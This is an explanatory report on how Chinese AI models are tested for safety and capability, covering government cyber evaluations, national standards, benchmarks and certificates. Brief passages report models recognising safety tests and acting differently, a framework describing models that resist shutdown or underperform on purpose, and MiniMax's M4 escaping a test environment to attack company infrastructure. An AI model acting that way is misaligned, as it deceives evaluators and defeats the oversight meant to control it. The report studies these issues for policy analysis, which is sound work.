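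In 2025, CAISI also tested how often DeepSeek V3.1 repeated Chinese government narratives that CAISI classed as misleading. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the model did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models. CAISI ran the model's weights locally, without DeepSeek's online filters, so the pattern probably comes from training.

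CAISI and the Chinese regulator disagree about what a safe answer is. CAISI counts it as a fault when a model repeats the Chinese government's official line, while under GB/T 45654 an answer that harms the national image is unqualified. A change that improves a model's score on one test could therefore lower its score on the other.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. When NIST, CAISI's parent institute, published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This role in promoting industry may have influenced which weaknesses CAISI looked for and how the department presented them, but it is no reason to reject the measurements.

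### Cyberattacks and biology

CAICT has also tested for more severe risks. In July 2025 it rated 15 models on the safety of the code they write: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". These ratings apply to models, not to filed chatbots. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), one of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model.

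CAICT has no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of Chinese models. But it depends on companies' cooperation and recruits participants for its state safety benchmark through an industry alliance. It left most of the results in its November 2025 report anonymous, so they are of little use to a customer choosing a model.

In 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 and considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI rated the model as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall abilities and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber abilities. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did. But it seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

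In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber operations or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI campaigns for stronger safeguards, but its finding on cyberattacks agrees with CAISI's. Refusing is not always better, because people who defend networks also need to find flaws and show that an attacker could use them.

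The most detailed published figures are for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested it in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights, so they used a hosted version. Their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) has two parts.

The first part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most dangerous stage. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. With only 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate at that stage could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

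The second part was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most successful models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to establish these rates precisely. The network had no defenders, and the testers did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

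The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary attacker would face fewer refusals from Kimi K3 than from the American models, so the figures understate how useful it would be to that attacker by comparison.

Both governments have an interest in tracking a foreign rival's cyber abilities, but they reported that the Chinese model was well behind. A tester trying to raise alarm would not want that result.

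A newer problem for all these tests is that models can recognise them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, so good results are now weaker evidence of safety. It may also agree to a harmful request because it treats it as having no real consequences.

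### What the official list leaves out

The 31 risk types cover the content of a model's answers, while the cyber tests measure its abilities. A model could give 1,000 acceptable answers in the filing test and still be able to break into a network. The list of risk types omits help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also omits other "frontier" risks, which are severe risks from the most capable models: loss of human control, models that deceive their testers or hide their abilities, and agents that exceed their permissions.

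Defenders of the standard can reply that TC260 meant it as a minimum requirement for public content and that other Chinese documents deal with frontier risks. The second point is true. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework describes models that resist being switched off, deliberately perform worse when they notice a test, or break out of a test environment and attack real systems. It also discusses AI that improves itself and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Zhang and colleagues describe several earlier documents, listed in the table below.

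| Document | Frontier risks it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 (2024–2026) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control; more on agents in 3.0 | Guidance |
| TC260's emergency response guidelines (2025) | AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models | Guidance |
| AI Safety Commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Abuse of AI in "frontier fields" | Company pledge |
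| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control | Voluntary model for developers |

The last of these comes closest to a test. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a developer may have to stop developing or releasing a model. It also recommends specific tests for biological risks, but nobody has to adopt it. In the 2024 commitments, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, promised to test their models before release and throughout their use, but they didn't agree on a pass mark.

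None of the documents in the table requires developers to test a model for frontier risks before launch. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, conclude that the current rules mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes. They are arguing for mandatory tests for catastrophic risks, but the text of GB/T 45654 supports their reading. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, whose interview ChinAI summarises, also says that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. She thinks the system depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

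Another weakness in the idea of a minimum standard for public content is that the 2025 standard dropped TC260's earlier instruction to watch for such dangers. The drafters may have thought the instruction belonged in the framework instead, but the framework is only guidance.

In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when supervising companies. A mandatory standard for agents, now in preparation, could make part of this guidance binding.

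### What companies test and publish voluntarily

Few Chinese companies publish the results of their safety tests. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 models, including nine whose results were available at or before launch. The count measures how open the companies are rather than how safe their models are, because they may have tested many more models privately, and filing involves an assessment that goes to the regulator but not to the public.

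Several companies have recently gone further, especially with open weights, which the filing rules do not cover. In August 2026, Z.ai postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). MiniMax restricted some abilities of its M4 model in the public release and planned to offer them only to selected research institutions in China. MiniMax said M4 had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company's infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) describes the MiniMax case and a new DeepSeek policy that sets stricter safety conditions for releasing its most advanced models. The state-run *Global Times*, which published the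 article, presented these steps as evidence of Chinese companies' sense of responsibility.

DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI for an outside assessment of severe risks. According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms remove the most direct ways for a client to influence a report, but Concordia still has an interest in future commissions, and DeepSeek chose both the tester and the model.

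### A comparison of 24 countries

Like China, some other countries have more rules than tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well 24 countries, including China, have prepared for frontier risks. The researchers checked public documents against 130 yes-or-no criteria, grouped the criteria into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. The top two grades mean "relatively stable arrangements".

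| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Red-teaming, system tests and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

The researchers published no overall scores or rankings, so the study does not show whether China is ahead of or behind the others. They work mainly at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The contributors include foreign experts as well as CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, so some of them had a stake in how China appeared.

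The criteria also do not clearly distinguish content risks from frontier risks. One criterion is whether a country has arrangements for assessing safety before deployment, regardless of which dangers the assessment covers. China's filing procedure appears to meet this criterion without requiring any test for frontier risks.

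## Official tests of performance and safety

The filing test has no pass mark for accuracy or usefulness. State institutes test performance separately, under the GB/T 45288 series of national standards. They also build safety benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers. Companies take part voluntarily, and outsiders usually learn which models passed but not how well they did.

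### The national series on large models

The test methods are in the second part of the series, SAMR's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), which took effect on 28 February 2025. According to its introduction, Chinese and foreign organisations had produced more than 100 large models and leaderboards, and users could no longer judge the products effectively. The table combines the standard's outline with SESEC's list of projects from December 2025.

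| Part | Subject | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference architecture and general technical requirements | In force |
| 2 | Metrics and test methods | In force |
| 3 | Maturity levels for large-model services, and how to assess them | In force |
| 4 and 5 | Computer vision models; multimodal models | Recommended standards in preparation |
| 6 and 7 | Models for code; models for speech | Guidance documents in preparation |

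Part 2 measures what a model can do, and Part 3 grades a provider's service. CESI told SESEC that the series is China's first national framework for evaluating large models. All three published parts are recommended standards, and the filing documents do not include a performance score, so a company needs a score mainly to convince customers.

Anyone who wants to test a model, including a buyer, can use Part 2. Financial associations in Sichuan and Chongqing used it as the basis for *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南* (2025), a guide that helps local banks compare language models before choosing one. The China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA) has since issued a group standard for organizations that test models, T/CESA 1436.1-2025. CESA's *13 项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025) describes it as a framework of dimensions, tasks, metrics and methods for language models. This largely overlaps with Part 2,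 so a laboratory can choose between two Chinese methods.

### What the performance test covers

Part 2 lists 46 tasks, 30 for understanding and 16 for generation. The understanding tasks cover text, images, video and sound, alone or in combination. The generation tasks include summarising reports, translating, writing code, and producing pictures, video or speech.

The standard divides each task into abilities. Mathematical reasoning, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, everyday word problems and statistics. Causal reasoning includes counterfactuals, in which the model works out what would have happened under different conditions.

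Testers give a text-only model 17 of the 46 tasks. Twelve are basic, such as classifying texts, answering questions, holding a conversation and translating. The other five are advanced: handling long documents, doing mathematics, understanding code, writing code, and producing structured data in formats such as JSON. Testers may move to the advanced tasks only after a model has passed the basic ones. The standard does not define a pass, so each testing body has to set its own threshold.

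### Test sets and repeated runs

Testers prepare at least 200 items for each ability, combining public datasets with questions of their own. The items cover a range of subjects and situations, and testers update the set regularly. They run the whole set three times and average the results. If the model has a programming interface, a script submits the questions in bulk. Otherwise, testers use the website or app as an ordinary user would.

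A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and three runs reduce the effect of this variation on the score, but not the effect of which questions the testers chose. If a model can correctly answer 80% of all possible questions of some type, its score on a random 200 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, so scores between about 74% and 86% would be unsurprising. A lead of three or four points over a model that another laboratory tested with different questions is therefore very little evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

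### Scores calculated by software

For most understanding tasks, testers calculate accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. For some, they also calculate recall and the F1 score.

Suppose testers give a model 200 customer messages, of which 20 are complaints, and ask it to find the complaints. It flags 24 messages, and 15 of those are complaints. It has missed five complaints, wrongly flagged nine other messages and correctly left 171 unflagged.

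- Accuracy is (15 + 171) / 200 = 93%.
- Precision, the share of flagged messages that are complaints, is 15 / 24 = 62.5%.
- Recall, the share of complaints that the model found, is 15 / 20 = 75%.
- F1, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 0.625 × 0.75 / (0.625 + 0.75) = 68.2%.

A model that never flagged anything would be almost as accurate, at 90%, but its recall and F1 would be zero. A note in the standard warns that accuracy is unreliable when one category is much larger than the other.

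Translation has its own metric, BLEU, which compares the model's version with a reference translation:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ *wₙ* log *pₙ*)

Here *pₙ* is the share of *n*-word sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, *wₙ* is the weight given to sequences of that length, and BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. The standard also defines Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

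Both metrics measure overlap in wording, not correctness. If the reference is "the meeting moves to Wednesday afternoon", the answer "the meeting moves to Friday afternoon" has a Rouge-L score of 83% because it shares five of the six words, although the day is wrong. The answer "It is now on Wednesday afternoon" has the right day but scores 33%.

### Scores from people and from other models

Raters score each answer to the remaining tasks from 1 to 5, first overall and then separately for relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, instruction-following, truthfulness and harmfulness. A high harmfulness score means that the model refuses harmful requests. Harmful content includes anything contrary to "socialist core values". This scoring is more lenient than the filing test, in which a single listed risk makes an answer unqualified.

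The scale has some flaws. An answer that is about 60% useful gets 3 for usefulness, but an answer with 60% of its information missing also gets 3 for completeness. The descriptions for harmfulness concern how a model handles harmful questions in general, which a rater cannot judge from one answer. Testing bodies must train their raters and check whether the raters' scores agree, which these flaws make necessary.

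The standard assigns nearly all generation tasks to human raters. This includes code generation, even though the standard's description of that task covers whether the program runs and gives correct results. A computer could check both more cheaply and reliably.

Testers may also use a large model as the judge. They must turn the scoring rules into clear instructions for it and have people review its work, and they may compare several judges. The standard does not cover the risk that a judge gives higher scores to answers written in its own style or produced by a model from the same company. Using judges from several developers would reduce that risk.

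Testers report automatic and human scores separately, for example 85% for mathematics and 4.1 out of 5 for summaries, and the standard has no formula for combining them. It prescribes weighted averages of the human ratings but does not give the weights. Any overall ranking therefore depends on the testing body's choices, and two bodies could rank the same models differently from identical results.

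### Who has passed

CESI began testing models for conformity before the series took its present form. In December 2023 it announced that models from 360, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were the first four to pass its "Large Model Standard Compliance Assessment" (Global Times, *Four Chinese generative AI models pass official assessment*, 2023). The assessment covered general ability, intelligence and safety in language, speech and images. The newspaper gave no scores or pass mark. China had more than 130 large language models at the time, so one can infer little about the rest from four passes without knowing how many had applied.

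CESI does not appear to have published a similar list for the 2025 standard. A customer who wants to know a model's results would have to ask the developer for the test report, and developers have little reason to share poor results.

CAICT has tested performance for even longer. In June 2023, a model from 360 became the first to pass its evaluation of the "basic capabilities" of language models, according to TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China to pass industry* (2023). CAICT sometimes awards grades as well as passes. In August 2026, iFlytek announced that CAICT had given its assistant for tenders and purchasing a "4+", the highest grade then available. 证券时报, a securities newspaper, took the news from iFlytek's social media account, and results that companies publicize themselves are bound to be favorable.

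University rankings are more open. In August 2025, the University of Hong Kong's business school ranked 36 Chinese and American models by their reasoning in Chinese. Its report, *港大經管學院發佈中文語境下AI「最強大腦」評測* (2025), put ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro first overall and OpenAI's GPT-5 second, while other models led on the two component tests, basic logic and reasoning in context. The order therefore depends on the task, which a list of passes would not show.

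### The safety benchmark of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an institute under MIIT, invited companies and experts to help it build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that applications were due the next day. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to help it comply with the rules.

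The benchmark is to have six dimensions (content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness) and cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654 also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the centre very probably adopted that list, although Chen does not name the standard. Four of the dimensions also fit the list fairly well: content safety and value alignment correspond to its political and other forbidden content, fairness to discrimination, and privacy protection to the rights of others.

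Robustness would be the main addition. The centre plans to use fuzzing, in which software generates large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs, along with stress tests and human oversight. The benchmark's targets include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The filing test does not require such prompts, so the benchmark could expose weaknesses that filing misses. In July it was still a plan, with no pass mark and no requirement to take part.

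### CAICT's older benchmark

CAICT has run its AI Safety Benchmark since April 2024, with an industry alliance and more than 30 organisations. According to CAICT's report on AI safety in industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the benchmark has more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods. One of these is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

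| | MIIT centre's benchmark | CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Recruiting partners in July 2026 | In use since April 2024 |
| Scope | Six dimensions, 31 risks | At first red lines, data security and social ethics; since 2025 content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks |
| Attacks | Fuzzing, stress tests, jailbreaks | More than 20 methods |
| Frontier risks | No separate dimension | One of five dimensions |

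CAICT has extended its benchmark as new weaknesses appeared. For models that write code, it built over 15,000 test items from real open-source projects, covering nine programming languages and 13 attack methods. With Ant Group, it also examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before its answer. According to ChinAI, 6% of these reasoning texts touched on sensitive subjects. CAICT called this a new type of content risk, and a test of final answers alone would not detect it.

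Another CAICT test measured hallucinations, which it divides into outputs that contradict known facts and outputs that contradict what the user supplied. CAICT found hallucinations in more than 10% of the outputs of language models and more than 30% of those of multimodal models, and concluded that all current large models had a serious problem. Such rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so they don't show how often a chatbot misleads its users in ordinary conversation.

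For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. ChinAI lists tests of smartphones, development platforms and security agents as well as models, so the benchmark has become a set of product tests from which a company can choose the ones that suit its products.

The MIIT centre and CAICT both say that existing tests are inadequate. In January 2026, CAICT wrote that industry had not agreed on methods, datasets or metrics, so results from different institutions were hard to compare. A second benchmark will make comparison easier only if the two institutes share questions or scoring rules.

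### What metrology could add

In May 2026, SAMR and the National Development and Reform Commission issued a guideline for building an AI metrology system. Metrology is the science of measurement. CGTN lists the guideline's six areas as foundational support, general technology, core technology, technical standards for metrology, metrology services, and the use of AI in metrology. SAMR presented the guideline as part of a shift in China's AI industry from expanding computing power to improving quality. The guideline is a plan for developing measurement capacity, and it does not replace GB/T 45288 or set a pass mark for any model.

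Two basic ideas from metrology, repeatability and traceability, would fill gaps in the present tests. A measurement is repeatable if the same tester gets nearly the same result under the same conditions. It is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to an agreed reference. For example, a shop's scales are traceable because an inspector checks them against weights checked against a national standard.

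The three runs in Part 2 help with repeatability as long as the model stays the same. A developer can change an online model between runs without telling the tester, so a laboratory would need to record the exact version, the settings and any instructions added to the questions. If a large model is used to judge the answers, the laboratory would need to record its version too.

Traceability is harder, because intelligence has no standard unit like the kilogram. Laboratories could use a reference model to compare their results. Suppose a new model scores 84% on laboratory A's questions and 76% on laboratory B's. Both laboratories then test the same open-weight model, whose weights never change, and it scores 70% at A and 62% at B. B's questions are evidently about eight points harder, which accounts for the difference between the new model's two scores. The correction is rough, since questions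 that are hard for one model may be easy for another, but without it the two scores cannot be compared.

### Leaked questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include test questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on them may remember the answers instead of working them out. Suppose half of a test's questions come from a public dataset that a model saw in training. If the model can answer 95% of those questions and 70% of unfamiliar ones, it would score 82.5% instead of 70%, even though it is no more capable.

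Part 2 reduces this risk by having testers add their own questions and update the set regularly. It does not specify how often, while GB/T 45654 requires new questions at least once a month. Part 2 also does not require testers to keep questions secret or look for signs of contamination. A simple check would be to score public and new questions separately. A much higher score on the public questions than on new ones of similar difficulty suggests that the model has seen the public ones.

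Test questions can also leak through cooperation with industry. The MIIT centre is recruiting companies to build its benchmark, and CAICT built its own with an industry alliance. Companies know where their models fail and can contribute realistic cases, but a company that helps write the questions can also train its models on them. The institutes could avoid this by writing the final questions themselves and using companies' questions only for practice.

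### Tests that age

A test becomes outdated when most models get nearly everything right, or when people start using models for work it does not cover. Some tasks in Part 2, such as splitting Chinese sentences into words and labelling each word as a noun or verb, come from an earlier period of language technology. None of the 46 tasks requires a model to work as an agent that uses tools over many steps. The closest is task decomposition, in which the model plans the steps but does not carry them out.

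Individual test results become outdated even faster. Baidu upgraded ERNIE Bot to version 3.5 in May 2023 and to version 4.0 that October, according to Global Times. At that pace, a tested version could be replaced within half a year.

TC28/SC42 plans to keep developing its evaluation benchmarks for large models and is adding documents for particular kinds of model, such as video and speech. China Telecom's *认知对齐·场景深耕·生态协同* (2026) predicts a move from general benchmarks to specialised ones, and CAICT wants regulators, leading companies and research institutes to write safety tests for each industry. In *M3-SafetyBench*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues criticise existing safety benchmarks for concentrating on a single kind of attack or a narrow range of tasks. Their benchmark combines general questions with questions from education.

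A hospital would learn more from a test based on medical records than from one based on general knowledge. But specialised tests need experts to write and mark them, and they produce more results that can't be compared with each other. Updating a test often also makes its results harder to compare. If a model scores 80% in spring and 85% on new questions in autumn, the model may have improved or the questions may have become easier. Testers can find out which by reusing some secret questions in each round, or by running the same reference model each time.

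### Institutes that write the tests they run

CESI evaluates models and also heads the list of more than 70 organisations that drafted Part 2. The list includes all four companies that passed CESI's first assessment in 2023. CAICT's position is similar. TechNode reported that its working group on large models had vice-chairs from iFlytek, Huawei and Baidu. CAICT also led the drafting of a series of industry standards on large-model platforms that MIIT approved in August 2026.

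This overlap makes sense because few organisations in China know how to test large models, and people who run tests notice faults in a standard sooner than people who only write it. The drafters of Part 2 also include large buyers, such as China Southern Power Grid and China Railway Construction, which gain from a demanding test. But an institute that needs companies to join its committees and enter its evaluations has a reason not to embarrass them, and publishing only passing results benefits both the institute and the companies.

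CAICT proposes more cooperation with third parties and more testing in controlled environments, partly to check whether companies' safety disclosures are true. It cites a pilot in Singapore that tested AI systems from companies in several countries under one framework, and whose organisers published the common problems and best practices. These proposals would make companies more accountable, but not the institutes. To make themselves more accountable, CESI and CAICT would have to let another laboratory repeat a sample of their tests, or publish full scores along with questions they no longer use.

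## Certificates that a large-model company can obtain

A company that has passed a CESI or CAICT test usually wants something to show its customers. Chinese institutes, associations and certification bodies offer many documents called certificates, but most of those for large models record the result of a single test. Few come from certification in the strict sense, in which a licensed body follows published rules, grants a certificate for a fixed period and keeps checking afterwards.

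### What a full certification involves

State rules in two neighbouring fields set out the whole certification process. One set, CNCA's *网络关键设备和网络安全专用产品安全认证实施规则* (2023), covers firewalls and similar products. It requires tests of a sample product, and surveillance after the certificate is issued. The certifier normally treats each product model or version as a separate unit, and an applicant that wants to group several versions has to explain how they differ. The rules also set out how a certifier changes, extends, suspends or withdraws a certificate.

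The state's rules for certifying how organisations handle personal information, *个人信息保护认证实施规则* (2022), add an on-site audit. A technical institute first examines the applicant's systems, then the certifier's auditors visit, and the certifier decides based on both reports. It can set a deadline for correcting shortcomings, but it fails applicants that deceive it. The main requirements come from GB/T 35273, which is only a recommended standard, so a state scheme could also be based on GB/T 45654, another recommended standard.

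Certifying a chatbot would require testing its answers and auditing the training data, records and staff. The certificate would have to name the version tested. After an update, the provider would report the change and the certifier would decide whether to test again.

Certifiers can also write their own rules, so two certifiers can sell certificates against the same standard with different sample sizes and follow-up checks. A customer has to read both sets of rules to compare the certificates. CNCA addressed the filing of such rules in a 2015 notice, and in December 2023 it published a draft revision meant to hold certifiers more firmly responsible for them.

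### Certificates against GB/T 45654

The assessment methods in Appendix B of the safety standard are a convenient starting point for certifiers. The state certifier CCRC (the China Cybersecurity Review, Certification and Market Regulation Big Data Centre) helped draft the standard.

The carmaker Li Auto was one of the first companies to advertise a certificate for GB/T 45654. *Li Auto Receives the First Batch of Automotive Generative AI Security Evaluation* (2025) reports that the model in its cars received a "Generative Content Security Evaluation Certificate" from the automotive committee of CCIA, a cybersecurity industry association. A separate service platform issued a report on how the system labels AI-generated content. Based on these two documents, Li Auto claimed to be the first Chinese carmaker to pass both GB/T 45654 and the mandatory labelling standard, GB 45438.

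The issuer calls the document an "evaluation certificate", a more modest term than "certified", the word used in the announcement. The document is evidence that an industry committee judged that the model met the standard. Whether anyone checks the model again depends on the committee's rules, since GB/T 45654 has no certification procedure or period of validity.

A certificate's validity period would be hard to choose. Three years is a common term for other products, but providers renew their test questions monthly, so a three-year certificate would cover about 36 versions of the question bank and probably several generations of the model.

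Such a certificate adds fairly little for a public chatbot, because the provincial office and CAC both test the model during filing. It would mainly add an outside audit of records that the provider otherwise assesses itself. It could be more useful where there is no filing. For example, a bank that buys a model for its own staff could ask the supplier for a certificate instead of running the whole assessment itself.

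### CAICT's evaluations

CAICT offers its evaluations under the label "trustworthy AI" (可信AI). A company registers for the tests that suit its product and receives a certificate if it passes. Some certificates include a grade.

CAICT's certificate is best read as a short test report. It applies only to the version CAICT tested, so a developer that replaces the model needs a new test to make the same claim about the new one. The certificate has no legal effect of its own, but a buyer can ask for it in a tender.

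Testing under the performance standards, the GB/T 45288 series, works similarly. In December 2025, the *网信产业动态周报* (2025), a weekly digest from a national research centre for industrial control security, reported that CNAS had accredited the testing capability for the series. This accreditation covers the testers, not the models. Testers had by then completed over 1,000 evaluation tasks for nearly 30 developers, with more than 950,000 calls to models, or roughly 950 calls per task. Testing one ability on 200 questions three times already takes 600 calls, so most of the tasks must be parts of evaluations rather than full evaluations of a model.

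### The evaluation centre's qualification for service firms

In June 2026, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a state body, published a guide to a new qualification for firms that provide AI safety services, such as securing a client's model, data or computing environment. A large-model company could apply if it sells such services, but it is perhaps more likely to look for the qualification when choosing a contractor.

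CNITSEC's AI safety service qualification has five levels, taken from GB/T 20261-2020, a national standard on the maturity of security engineering. They range from carrying out the basic work to continuously improving methods. For the first level, *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南（人工智能安全类一级）* (2026) requires a firm to show that it can perform 12 kinds of safety work, including assessing training infrastructure, checking that data use is legal, isolating the systems that run a model and intercepting dangerous outputs. The firm must also meet six project management requirements and have at least four full-time registered information security professionals, a title that CNITSEC itself awards. No client may have rejected one of the firm's AI safety projects in the past two years.

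The procedure has four stages:

1. The firm sends in its application and evidence, on paper and on a disc or USB stick. A project manager checks whether the evidence is sufficient.
2. The two sides sign a contract and the firm pays.
3. Assessors read the firm's records, interview staff and watch them use their tools. A panel of experts then reviews the assessors' conclusion.
4. If the panel agrees, CNITSEC issues the certificate and publishes the firm's name.

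Certification should take no more than six months, not counting the time the firm needs to supply missing documents, sign and pay. The price is 36,000 yuan (about US$5,000), made up of 21,000 for the audit and 15,000 for three years of annual fees, so the certificate presumably lasts three years. To renew it, a firm applies at least six months before expiry and goes through the same procedure at the same price.

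CNITSEC does not schedule inspections between audits. It can examine a firm's record of complaints when it sees a need, and can punish violations with a warning, a deadline for correction, or suspension or cancellation of the certificate. An update to a client's model does not affect the certificate, because CNITSEC assessed the firm rather than the model.

In its guide, CNITSEC describes the qualification as an independent and impartial basis for choosing a supplier, and lists consulting, project supervision and development services among its own functions. Selling advice in the same field where it assesses firms may give it a conflict of interest, and the guide does not explain how it keeps the two roles apart. CNITSEC also has commercial partners in its research. One of them, the testing company Integrity Technology (永信至诚), helped write CNITSEC's white paper on AI safety testing and then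 promoted its own testing platform in the announcement (环球网, *永信至诚深度参编《人工智能安全风险测评(2025 年)》白皮书正式发布*, 2025).

| | Evaluation against GB/T 45654 | CAICT evaluation | CNITSEC qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A generative AI service, such as an in-car assistant | A model, platform or application | A firm that provides AI safety services |
| Basis | GB/T 45654 and the issuer's rules | CAICT's test sets and industry standards | CNITSEC's criteria, with levels from GB/T 20261-2020 |
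| Steps | Set by the issuer; Appendix B of the standard gives the methods | Registration, test, certificate | Application, contract, assessment, expert review, certificate |
| Later checks | Depend on the issuer | New rounds that a company may enter | No fixed inspections; full audit at renewal |
| Validity | The standard sets none | Describes the tested version | Three years, judging by the fee |
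| After a model update | Provider must reassess if the update is important | Needs a new test | No effect |
| Legal effect | Does not replace filing | None of its own | None of its own; can help a buyer choose |

### Certificates for people, devices and chips

Other new certificates have "AI" in their names but do not involve testing the model. In June 2026, CCRC issued its first certificates for AI safety officers. Candidates pass an assessment on governance, risk management, technical protection and law, according to 星沙时报's *首批人工智能安全官证书颁发* (2026). An officer's knowledge of these subjects may help a company prepare for a filing or an audit.

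Caixin's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026) reports that 66 devices from 17 companies received the first "Level 3" certificates for intelligent devices in July. The article refers to a national standard introduced in May, which is very probably the grading document that the market regulator approved in April, although that is formally a guidance document (GB/Z). The level indicates how much a phone or other device can do with AI, so a higher level does not mean that its model gives safer answers.

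CNITSEC's certificates for AI chips matter more commercially than any of these. In May 2026, it and the state's evaluation centre for secrecy technology approved nine chips from seven makers, including Huawei and Alibaba, as "secure and reliable", according to Yicai's *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*. Cambricon, one of China's best-known chip designers, was not on the list. Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement* describes the certificates, which are valid for three years, as effectively a purchasing catalogue for government agencies and central state-owned companies. A developer that wants to sell to these customers may have to run its model on a listed chip, although the chip's certificate does not cover the safety of the model's answers.

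### How a pass becomes a "national" approval

CAC, not CESI, decides whether a chatbot may open to the public. Misunderstandings of CESI's test usually begin with a true statement. When the first four models passed the test in December 2023, Global Times called it an official assessment, which was fair because CESI is a state institute. The Decoder's *China releases first four politically approved language models* then wrongly described the result as political approval.

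In August 2025, iFlytek (2025) announced that its medical model was the first in China "to pass the national technical assessment" for medical applications. A hospital cannot tell from this phrase who ran the test, which tasks it included or what score the model needed. "National" may mean that a state institute ran the test, that the test used a national standard or that the government approved the product, but only government approval would be official permission.

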